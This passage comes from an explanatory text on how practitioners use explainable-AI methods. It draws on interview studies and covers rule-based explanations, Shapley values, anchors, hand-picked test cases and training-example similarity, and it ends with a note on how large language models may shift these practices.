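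Two of the 14 people Habiba and colleagues interviewed used rules. A data scientist gave business clients plots and rules, including "what if" explanations of how a result would change. A data engineer at a company that builds explainable systems for the insurance industry used rules partly to meet legal requirements. Both also used Shapley values. Habiba and colleagues do not name the algorithm that produced the rules, which may have been anchors or paths through a decision tree. Outside industry, Pasquato and colleagues used anchors to explain predictions about black holes in star clusters.

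Examples are more common in practice than the surveys suggest, because engineers often pick them without a special algorithm. The model builders in Hong and colleagues' study worked with experts to write test cases for which the model should behave as expected. They also searched for edge cases, on which it was uncertain or might behave strangely. These resemble prototypes and criticisms, but people choose them by judgement, to test the model, not to describe the data. A consultant in the study said that people respond much better to "use cases and anecdotes" than to mathematics. Bhatt and colleagues found engineers checking whether the training examples most similar to a case made sense.

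Large language models may change which formats organisations favour. The specialists in Dhaini and colleagues' study found their usual methods infeasible for models of that size, and much of the recent research on tracing predictions to training data concerns these models.
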